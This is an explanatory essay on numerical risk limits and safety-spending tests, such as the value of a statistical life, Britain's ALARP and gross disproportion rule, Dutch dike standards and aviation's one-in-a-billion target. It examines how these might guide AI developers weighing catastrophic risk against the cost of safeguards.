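# Numerical safety targets and safety spending for AI developers facing rare catastrophic risk

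## What a safety target says, and why an AI developer might need one

A numerical safety target is a stated limit on how often a particular kind of accident may happen. A common target for nuclear reactors is less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Regulators in such industries also have tests for deciding when a further cut in risk is worth its cost. Engineers and regulators devised these targets and tests for the kind of decisions that companies building the most advanced AI systems now face.

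Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance, in any one year, that its systems will kill a million people or leave humanity permanently unable to control them. A safeguard, such as much heavier monitoring and slower releases, would halve that chance and cost $1 billion a year. Is the present risk acceptable, and must the company pay for the safeguard? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other. A company might run a risk that nobody should accept and have no affordable way to lower it, or it might run a tolerable risk that it could halve at very little cost.

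The figures are invented, but the predicament is real. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The company told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that the returns on safety spending are unclear. The prospectus gave no figure for that spending, though the company had said earlier that month that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. Whether 6% is too little depends on how large the risk is and how much the work reduces it.

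In August 2026, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because the rating is in words, readers can tell that the estimated risk rose but not by how much. It may have doubled or grown a hundredfold, so nobody can weigh the increase against the price of a safeguard.

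### Events, rates and units of exposure

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A target therefore has to specify the harm before it sets a probability, and "catastrophe" covers a very wide range of harms. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute uses "catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the number in the laws. A company could reasonably tolerate very different probabilities for the two.

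A safety target also includes a rate, given as a frequency or a probability. A frequency is the number of events per unit of exposure, such as 0.04 accidents a year, and it can exceed one. A probability lies between zero and one and is meaningful only for a stated period. For rare events over short periods the two numbers are nearly equal, so people use them interchangeably, but the difference grows as the period lengthens. If an event has a constant frequency *f* per year, the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ft*).

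A 1% chance of a catastrophe each month adds up to an 11.4% chance over a year. To get through the year without a catastrophe, a company has to avoid one in all twelve months, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 88.6%.

The number of installations matters as much as the length of time. If each reactor has a severe accident once in 10,000 years on average, 400 reactors will together have 400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years on average. The actual intervals vary, so over any given 25 years the chance of at least one accident is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. The same problem applies to AI, though there are fewer developers than reactors. If ten developers each just met a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, and their risks added up, the world would face a catastrophe about once in 1,000 years, ten times the rate for any single developer.

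Industries choose a unit that suits what they operate. Aviation uses failures per flight hour. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one failure per century. For equipment that stands idle until an emergency, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure per demand. An emergency shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands and faces ten demands a year fails about once in 100 years. The same calculation gives a worse result for a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model. If it fails once per million dangerous requests and receives ten million a year, it fails about ten times a year.

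Nobody has settled on a natural unit for AI. It could be a year of a company's operation, a model's time on the market, a training run or a single request. Anterola and colleagues get from attempts to years, for the deliberate misuse of a model, by multiplying three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and each success causes $5 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. The method is to calculate this figure for each route to harm, subtract the harm the same attackers would be expected to cause without AI, and add up the differences. The total is then scaled by how widely the developer releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and a model that anyone can download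 may count as more, since users can strip out its safeguards. The values in the cyber version of this formula are illustrative assumptions, so for now it is useful for showing which quantities a developer would have to measure.

For accidents with no attackers to count, risk can usually be stated only per period of time, and the choice of period can change how large the risk looks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of four leading AI models estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The last column of the table below converts each forecast into the constant yearly rate that would produce it.

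| Period, from September 2026 | Forecast probability | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| To the end of 2030 | 0.47% | about 1 in 900 per year |
| To the end of 2050 | 6% | about 1 in 400 per year |
| To the end of 2100 | 12.3% | about 1 in 570 per year |

AI as a whole would just meet the reactor figure of 1 in 10,000 on the twelve-month forecast, but would miss it by a factor of 25 on the forecast to 2050. The forecasts differ because the panel expects the danger to grow as the technology does, so a developer that reports only next year's risk would be reporting the lowest of them. A yearly limit on a technology that changes this fast requires a new risk estimate at least once a year.

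### One person's risk and everyone's

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person. Societal risk is the yearly probability of an accident that kills many people at once. Two activities can have the same individual risk but very different societal risks. For example, a town of a million people might have two factories. One kills a single resident every year in a small accident. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exploding and killing 1,000 residents. A resident's individual risk from each factory is one in a million per year, and each factory kills an average of one person a year. Most people would still want a separate rule for the factory that can explode.

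The two measures converge as an accident kills a larger share of the population. If an event that kills a tenth of humanity has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average person's individual risk is 1 in 100,000 per year. If the event kills everybody, individual risk equals the frequency of the event, and no one can reduce their risk by moving away from the plant.

The averages in the factory example are expected losses. An expected loss is the probability of each outcome times its severity, added up over all the outcomes. For the company with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die. Expected loss is useful for comparing rare disasters and common accidents on one scale, but it doesn't show which of the two a company risks. It also requires a measurable harm. Permanent loss of human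 control has no agreed equivalent in deaths or dollars, so the calculation leaves it out until someone supplies one.

### What a lower risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on the harm that a measure should prevent and compares it with the measure's cost. When the harm is death, the analyst needs a value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Their VSL is therefore $10 million, or $100 divided by 1/100,000. The VSL reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, as when they pay extra for a safer car, and is not the price of a known person's life.

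The numbers that governments use come largely from the labour market. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* traces the long American consensus on the VSL to studies by the economist W. Kip Viscusi and others, who inferred it from people's choices about work. If a job with an extra yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, workers who take it are accepting a wage that implies a VSL of $10 million. The US government generally uses the same figure, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, though individual agencies differ a little. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, as prices and incomes have risen. The Environmental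 Protection Agency (EPA) figure was about $11.7 million, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026).

The EPA has since stopped using it for some purposes. In a January 2026 air pollution rule, the agency declined to put a money value on avoided illness and death because it said such figures suggested more certainty than the evidence allowed, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Critics accused the agency of valuing life at zero. Whether or not the EPA was right about air pollution, for which researchers have decades of health data, false certainty is a greater concern for AI.

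Halving the risk prevents 50 expected deaths a year. At $10 million each, the benefit is $500 million, so the safeguard fails because it costs $1 billion. It still fails at the Department of Transportation's value, which raises the benefit to $710 million. But if the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the company's estimate, the benefit at $10 million per death is $5 billion, five times the cost. The probability therefore affects the result far more than the VSL does, although arguments over the VSL attract more indignation. Errors of that size are possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's human experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and its panel of AI models put it at 6%. The Institute also cites an estimate of 25%, for human extinction within the next few decades, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

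A VSL is based on small risks, and scaling it up to large ones soon gives strange results. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. A safeguard can also be well worth buying for society but a poor investment for the company that pays for it. The $500 million in the example is a benefit to the public, most of which the company will never receive. When Anthropic tells investors that the returns on safety are unclear, it is referring to its own returns.

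### Limits and spending tests

Safety rules in high-hazard industries come in two kinds. A limit is a level of risk that an operator may not exceed, whatever the cost of complying. A spending test compares the cost of a particular safety measure with its benefit. The simplest spending test is cost-benefit analysis. The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is stricter, because a company may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

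A risk limit and a spending test can lead to opposite decisions about the same safeguard. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, the company in the example is running ten times the permitted risk. The safeguard would reduce that risk only to 1 in 20,000, so the company would have to find further measures or stop. It could not justify exceeding the limit by showing that the safeguard fails the cost-benefit test. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the company would already comply, and only a spending test could require it to do more.

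Neither rule is enough on its own. If there is only a limit, an operator just under it can ignore an improvement that costs almost nothing, while a spending test alone lets an operator keep running a terrible risk as long as every remedy is expensive. Many industries therefore use both, as Koessler and colleagues describe. Risk above a certain level is unacceptable, and below that level the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more becomes unreasonable.

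The main reason for an AI developer to set a numerical limit in advance is that a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and a limit chosen beforehand makes that harder. Koessler and colleagues add that limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. They concede that a limit also gives the company a reason to underestimate its risks. Spending tests are weak in a different way, because they rely on cost-benefit analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that such analysis handles deep uncertainty and hard-to-measure harms poorly, and both are common in AI.

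AI companies mostly state their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards, and seldom as probabilities of harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve developers, and no developer scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

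## From 1949: the British rule that safety spending stops only at gross disproportion

The British test for safety spending comes from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground road collapsed, and his employer, the National Coal Board, argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in all its pits. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was "reasonably practicable" for the Board to make the roof and sides of the road secure. The court found against the Board, and one of the judges, Lord Justice Asquith, described a way to decide what is reasonably practicable that British regulators still use.

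Asquith's test requires the mine owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the risk in place only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. The owner must therefore take a precaution even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. The burden of proof is on the owner, so an injured worker need not show that the precaution was good value. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

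The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, still treats *Edwards v National Coal Board* as the key case on "reasonably practicable" in its guidance to inspectors, because the courts have given little other guidance on what the phrase means. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended this wording to workplaces of every kind, obliging employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers more often speak of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and HSE applies the same tests to both phrases. It reads the rules on major chemical hazards, which demand "all necessary measures", in the same way.

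### The test as a calculation

Neither Asquith nor the Act supplied any numbers. Regulators and engineers have since turned the weighing into a formula, under which a company must adopt a safety measure unless

cost > disproportion factor × deaths averted per year × years × value per death

Multiplying the last three terms gives the expected benefit of the measure. The disproportion factor is the number of pounds the company must be ready to spend for each pound of benefit. With a factor of 1, the formula is ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

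HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant process that could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340, some of them permanently. The estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE calculates the benefit of removing the risk completely by multiplying the number of people harmed by the value of preventing each harm, then by the frequency and by the 25 years.

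| Harm | People | Value per person (2003) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a factor of more than 10 unlikely here, even though the consequences are severe. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor. That sum is modest compared with 20 deaths because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its life. The casualties of one explosion would amount to £37 million on HSE's values.

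Intuition, even HSE's, is a poor guide to calculations like this. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. But if that explosion were as rare as the one at the chemical plant, preventing 150 deaths would be worth about £50,000 over 25 years. Even if the company had to spend 10 times that, it would owe only £500,000. It would have to spend the £1 million only if the explosion had a frequency of at least 1 in 50,000 per year.

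A company that wants to avoid a measure has a reason to exaggerate its cost, so HSE's rules on costs are detailed. The company may count installation, training, maintenance and the business it loses in a shutdown made solely to fit the measure. It may not count costs that fall on other people, or the cost of a deluxe version of the equipment. An oil company that stops pumping while it fits a safety device cannot count the value of the oil, because the oil is still in the field, but it can count interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. The company must subtract any savings from the total. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for major hazards, gives lower plant replacement costs as an example. HSE ignores the size and finances of the business, and even the viability of the project, so that every operator faces the same standard.

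Discounting also slightly favours safety spending. Under HSE's 2003 figures, a company may discount future health and safety benefits by at most 1.5% a year but must discount future costs by at least 3.5%. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE assumes that people value safety about 2% more each year as they grow richer. At these rates, a safety benefit of £1,000 a year for 25 years is worth about £20,700 today, while maintenance costing £1,000 a year over the same period counts as about £16,500.

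The frequency of a rare accident is an estimate, and HSE expects companies to test how much their answer depends on it. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Suppose a device that would remove the risk at the chemical plant costs £200,000. That is 21.5 times the benefit, more than even a factor of 10 would justify. But if an explosion were three times as likely, the spending limit would rise to nearly £280,000, which is more than the device costs. HSE would therefore not find the case against the device compelling unless the company had used cautious figures throughout.

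### How large the factor should be

No court has fixed the disproportion factor, and HSE has never published a formula for it. The best-known numbers come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. According to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, its nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors of other major hazards used similar ones.

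The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety, sets an upper and a lower level for each of several risks. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), which the economist John Fingleton wrote for the prime minister with a small taskforce, reports that in practice a nuclear operator at the upper level must accept costs of up to 10 times the benefit, and that this multiple falls to 1 at the lower level. At a multiple of 1, the operator may refuse a measure that costs a pound more than it is worth, which is hard to reconcile with HSE's statement that the disproportion "must always be gross".

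The choice of factor can determine whether a company must buy a safeguard. In the chemical plant example, the most the company has to spend rises from £9,300 with a factor of 1 to £93,000 with a factor of 10. The AI developer would have to buy the $1 billion safeguard with any factor of 2 or more, although the safeguard's benefit is only half its cost.

HSE derives the sliding scale from Tucker's remark that cost should weigh less as risk grows, but concedes that no authoritative case law confirms this reading. The remark doesn't obviously require a sliding scale, because the benefit term of the formula already includes the risk. Even without a factor, removing a danger of 1 in 1,000 is worth 100 times as much as removing a danger of 1 in 100,000, so a factor that also rises with the risk counts it twice.

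HSE has two reasons for doing this. First, people object more to one accident that kills ten than to ten accidents that kill one each, and the value per death doesn't account for that. Second, the larger factor partly compensates for imprecise estimates, which do more damage where the risk is high. The second reason is stronger. If the chemical plant's true explosion rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times the estimate, the plain benefit of removing the risk would be £93,000. A factor of 10 applied to the original estimate would already require the company to spend that much.

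The case against a large factor is that the money could do more good elsewhere. HSE bases its value for preventing a death partly on road safety figures, and a factor of 10 raises it from £1.3 million to £13.4 million. If road schemes that save a life for £1.3 million remain unbuilt, the same money would save ten people on the roads for each one it saves at the plant. However, any money the plant saved would not go to the highways budget.

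HSE's rule for choosing between options can push spending higher still. A company must compare each option with the present situation, rule out any whose cost is grossly disproportionate, and adopt whichever of the rest leaves the least risk. Suppose the chemical company could remove 80% of its risk for £50,000 or all of it for £90,000. The options cost 6.7 and 9.7 times their benefits, so if the limit is a factor of 10, both pass and the company must choose the more expensive one. But the extra £40,000 buys only £1,857 of extra benefit, so it costs more than 21 times what it gains.

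### Why good practice comes before calculation

Most British employers never do this kind of calculation. HSE's inspectors usually compare a company's controls with "relevant good practice", meaning controls that HSE already accepts as reducing a risk to ALARP. Whoever established the practice has already considered the risk, the cost and what is technically feasible, so a company that follows it can usually skip the analysis, though it still has the legal duty. A whole industry can be careless, and HSE warns companies not to assume that a universal practice satisfies the law.

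Starting from good practice also stops a company from using a calculation to avoid an established precaution. Under the checklist, a company can use cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice only if it shows "unequivocally" that its alternative works at least as well. The analysis cannot be used to justify an intolerable risk, excuse poor engineering or override a specific legal duty, and it is never enough on its own to make an ALARP case. These restrictions make sense when the company supplies the estimates and a small change in the assumed frequency can reverse the result.

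Good practice helps least when the technology is new. HSE requires an explicit evaluation of risk where no relevant practice exists. In its principles, it also recommends cost-benefit analysis when the practice is out of date or when hazards combine in ways the practice's writers did not foresee. A developer of advanced AI would be in this position for many of its safeguards, so it would have to rely on calculation where its estimates are weakest.

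ALARP also permits different levels of risk at old and new plants. Fitting a safeguard to an existing plant usually costs more than designing it into a new one, and an old plant has fewer years left to benefit from it. A measure required at every new plant may therefore be unreasonable at an old one. HSE also will not normally use the test to forbid a business. If a dangerous design is essential to the business, HSE considers how to reduce the risks of that design, though it expects such cases to be rare.

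### Expensive measures in the nuclear industry

Hitachi-GE's attempt to bring its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor to Britain led to a long argument over good practice. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of this type, and the company argued from international experience that this was ALARP. Fingleton recounts that some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B is a fundamentally different kind of reactor. The alternatives discussed included dual lifting systems, major changes to the building, and a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure, which would have meant redesigning the whole site.

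ONR eventually accepted the original design. Fingleton judges the alternatives grossly disproportionate and adds that some would have increased the risk. Under HSE's guidance, a company should not adopt a precaution that creates a greater danger than the one it removes, whatever its price. The review gives neither the price of the ramp nor the number of deaths it might have prevented, so readers cannot use it to calculate a cost per life saved. The company spent significant time and money on the argument.

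The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

Hitachi-GE conceded on another part of its design and added high-efficiency filters to ventilation systems. Fingleton puts the resulting reduction in emissions at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, and if each sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of death, as the standard model assumes, the filters cut an exposed person's yearly risk by 1 in 200 million. HSE doubles its value per death for cancer, to about £2.7 million, so this reduction is worth 1.3 pence per person per year. Even if 10,000 people received the full dose for 60 years, the filters would be worth about £8,000, or £80,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. This estimate is only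 a rough guide, because the standard model is very uncertain at such low doses.

Fingleton attributes such decisions mainly to incentives. A company often expects a fight with its regulator to cost more than the extra equipment, and much of the industry faces little competitive pressure to keep costs down. Regulators can reject a proposal without saying what would be good enough. Companies then treat guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements, and each new plant raises the standard for the next. ONR has acknowledged that both industry and regulators have sometimes read "reasonably practicable" in ways that led to disproportionate results. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes an industry that pushes ALARP to its limit because people see the consequences of a nuclear failure as so severe.

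### The dispute over "gross"

Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. Fingleton notes that judges in early cases asked only whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were "disproportionate to the risk involved", and that the stricter wording came later. The question reached the Supreme Court in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about hearing loss among workers in noisy knitting factories. Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his view required employers only to do what was reasonably practicable.

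Whether that remark binds other courts is disputed. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, attributes it to "the Court", but the sentence he quotes includes the words "in my view", which suggests it was one judge's opinion. Nail also has an interest in the matter, because his law firm, Burges Salmon, proposed a replacement test to Fingleton's taskforce, and he describes the test the taskforce recommended as substantively identical.

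Recommendation 8 of Fingleton's review would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of whether a measure is proportionate. That would depend on the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how much harm it could do and to how many people, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. The last factor would be a large change, because HSE now ignores a project's viability when it assesses cost. Under recommendation 8, a company could argue that a safeguard would stop a useful reactor from being built.

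Fingleton mainly argues that Britain is an outlier, since other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion and the International Commission on Radiological Protection refers only to "proportionate" decisions. He also wants nuclear companies to use cost-benefit analysis far more. Most of their ALARP arguments are now qualitative, and a company can hardly compare costs with benefits if it doesn't know what ratio the law allows. But recommendation 8 doesn't give a ratio either. A judge might read "proportionate" as a factor of 1 or something higher, and the list of considerations doesn't settle which.

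The review's examples also give little support for changing the legal test. By Fingleton's account, the ramp for the Hitachi-GE reactor was grossly disproportionate, so existing law allowed the company to refuse it. The filters would probably have failed the test even with a factor of 10. Both cases are evidence of timid companies and overcautious inspectors, and neither shows that the factor was too high. A better example would be a measure that the law required even though it cost, say, five times its benefit, but the review's discussion of gross disproportion doesn't include one.

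In the policy brief *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue more broadly that the review claims there is excessive caution without letting readers check the basis for that claim. They also argue that it neglects the distinctive danger of nuclear accidents, which are improbable but very severe. Fingleton says he left out direct references to the evidence behind his case studies partly so that people would speak openly. That is a fair reason, but without the references outsiders cannot judge how typical the cases are.

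Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers raise a different objection in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026). They accept that the present system is complex and slow, but warn that treating caution as inefficiency moves the baseline for judging proportionality. Two regulators could both ask what is proportionate and reach opposite decisions if one starts from a highly precautionary position and the other from the need to build quickly. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) also points out that a new definition under the 1974 Act could apply to every high-hazard industry the Act covers, although the review examined only nuclear power and defence.

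### The law in December 2026

The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle, but its detailed reply on this one was more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), ministers observed that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promised to define the term but not to abolish the test. They planned to consult industry and trade unions by the summer, rule out any option that reduced protection for workers or the public, and finish by the end of 2026. They also chose a different section of the 1974 Act for the new regulations from the one Fingleton had proposed.

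The wider programme soon fell behind. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, and in June a minister told Parliament that work on it was under way (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Nuclear Power*). In late July the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers could still find very little information about what the bill would contain. By the end of September, the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

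Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, makes the stronger claim that the same ten recommendations have been "implemented". The article, from late November, still gives the end of 2027 as the government's deadline for the whole programme. Reports on the reforms up to then mention no new statute or regulations on gross disproportion, so the rule from *Edwards* appears to remain in force.

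ONR can change its guidance without waiting for Parliament. In September it published a policy on good practice, which Wangmo's report also covers. The policy states that good practice is a regulatory concept with no prescribed place in law, and allows inspectors to draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry. ONR has also consulted on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

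## From 1953: how flood defence, aviation and nuclear power derived their frequency targets

The British judges of 1949 decided when an employer may stop paying for safety, but they did not name a level of risk at which a mine would be safe enough. Four years later, the Dutch government needed such a number. On 1 February 1953, a storm broke the sea dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. According to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, Dutch engineers had strengthened their dikes mainly from practical experience, without a specified level of safety. The government set up the Delta Commission, which had to decide how high to build the new dikes and therefore how often to accept a flood.

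The Dutch calculated their flood target from the costs of dikes and floods. Aviation regulators later derived theirs from the number of crashes, and American nuclear regulators set theirs at a small fraction of the risks people already faced.

### The cheapest dike

The commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam for help, and David van Dantzig published their method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). He fitted a line to records of high tides at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. On that line, tides become ten times as rare with every extra 75 centimetres of height. The records gave no sign of a maximum flood height, so any dike has some chance of being too low.

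Van Dantzig assumed that a low-lying area loses everything of value, worth *D* guilders, if the sea rises above its dikes, and loses nothing otherwise. Raising the dikes costs *k* guilders per metre plus a fixed cost. The yearly probability of a flood, *p*, is proportional to e^(−*αh*), where *h* is the height of the dikes and *α* measures how quickly extra height makes floods rarer.

The expected loss from floods is *pD* a year. To cover it for ever, the government could set aside a fund that earns interest at a rate *δ*, and the fund would have to contain *pD*/*δ*. The best height is the one that minimises the cost of the dike and the fund together:

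total cost = fixed cost + *kh* + *pD*/*δ*

Building higher adds *k* per metre to the cost of the dike and reduces the fund at a rate of *αpD*/*δ* per metre. It pays to keep building as long as the saving is larger than the cost. At the best height the two are equal, so *k* = *αpD*/*δ*, and therefore

best yearly probability of a flood = *kδ* / (*αD*)

More risk is worth accepting when dikes are expensive or interest rates are high, and less when a flood would do more damage.

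Van Dantzig knew most of these quantities only roughly, so he also worked out the answer for pessimistic values: a cost of 42 million guilders per metre, an *α* of 2.6 per metre, and an interest rate of 2% after subtracting the growth of national wealth. He put the goods at risk in central Holland at 10 billion guilders and doubled that to allow for deaths and other losses he could not price. With these values, the formula gives a best flood probability of about 1 in 62,000 per year, and the dikes would have to rise from 4.25 metres to about 6.35. Allowing for the dikes to sink by a metre per century relative to the sea raised his answer to 6.73 metres. He considered that combination of values too gloomy and judged that roughly 6 metres would be safe enough.

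The sea would exceed 6 metres about once in 200,000 years according to the line fitted to the Hook of Holland tides, or about once in 25,000 years using van Dantzig's pessimistic values.

The Delta Commission settled on a lower standard for central Holland, a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, which is about 5 metres at Hook of Holland on the same line. It accepted 1 in 4,000 for less populous parts of the coast. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a permitted probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, which also covers dikes that give way before the water reaches the top. Most of these standards lie between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 per year. The government based them partly on cost-benefit analysis and partly on the goal that, by 2050, nobody who lives behind a dike should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood.

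### What the dike formula leaves open

Van Dantzig's method is much better for choosing a dike's height than for choosing a flood probability. If a flood would do twice the damage he assumed, the best dike is only 27 centimetres higher, but the best probability is half as large. A rough damage estimate is therefore good enough for an engineer building a dike, but not for a regulator publishing a frequency target, because any error in the estimate changes the target by the same factor.

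For the same reason, any value per life that van Dantzig thought acceptable barely raised the dikes, and he saw no sense in adding a centimetre to account for human lives. He instead allowed for deaths by doubling the material losses. He calculated that this would value each life lost in 1953 at about 100,000 guilders, which he thought far too high as a general norm. He seems to have miscalculated, since losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders divided by 1,800 deaths come to about a million guilders per death.

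Van Dantzig had another reason for inflating the damage figure. People would rather spend a million guilders on dikes than lose a million in a flood, because a flood also brings disorder, disease and shock, perhaps during a war. They would therefore pay some multiple of the expected loss to prevent it. The British disproportion factor is a similar multiple, and neither van Dantzig nor the British courts could derive a value for it. He left the choice to "the responsible authorities rather than [...] scientists".

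His remaining doubts matter more as the disaster gets larger. If a flood covered enough of the country, the rest might lack the resources to reclaim the land, and the loss would rise sharply, approaching the end of the nation itself. He could estimate neither the probability of such a flood nor its cost. He also questioned whether a country should minimise its expected loss when it faces too few comparable risks for good and bad luck to average out, but he kept that criterion, mainly because it was simple.

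Economists later found a mistake in how van Dantzig's method handles growth. He allowed for rising wealth but assumed that engineers would restore the dikes to the same flood probability at each renewal. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, reported that analysts still used this formula half a century later, and called the solution "both incomplete and wrong". *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that a growing economy should control the expected yearly loss instead. If the damage a flood would do doubles, the permitted probability has to fall by about half to keep the expected loss the same. At 2% growth a year, the damage doubles every 35 years. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* replaces van Dantzig's solution with a schedule of repeated dike improvements. A fixed frequency target therefore becomes outdated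 when the possible damage grows, and for AI that damage may be growing much faster than 2% a year.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers in the 1960s had a long record of accidents, which van Dantzig lacked. But aircraft were coming to depend on more and more systems whose failure could destroy them, and checking each system against specific requirements no longer covered the ways failures could combine.

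British regulators worked out a numerical answer for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which adopted their numbers in 1982, recounts the derivation in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers. The steps are:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them, or one per ten million hours. The rest had other causes.
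3. The systems of a new aircraft should do no worse, so together they may cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours.
4. An aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Shared equally, the allowance for each is one per billion hours.

The calculation is 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The last step is a convenience that lets engineers check one failure condition at a time, each against its own allowance. Without it, they could not tell whether an aircraft met the target until they had analysed all its systems together. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), Europe's regulators at the time, acknowledged in *System Design and Analysis* that they had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

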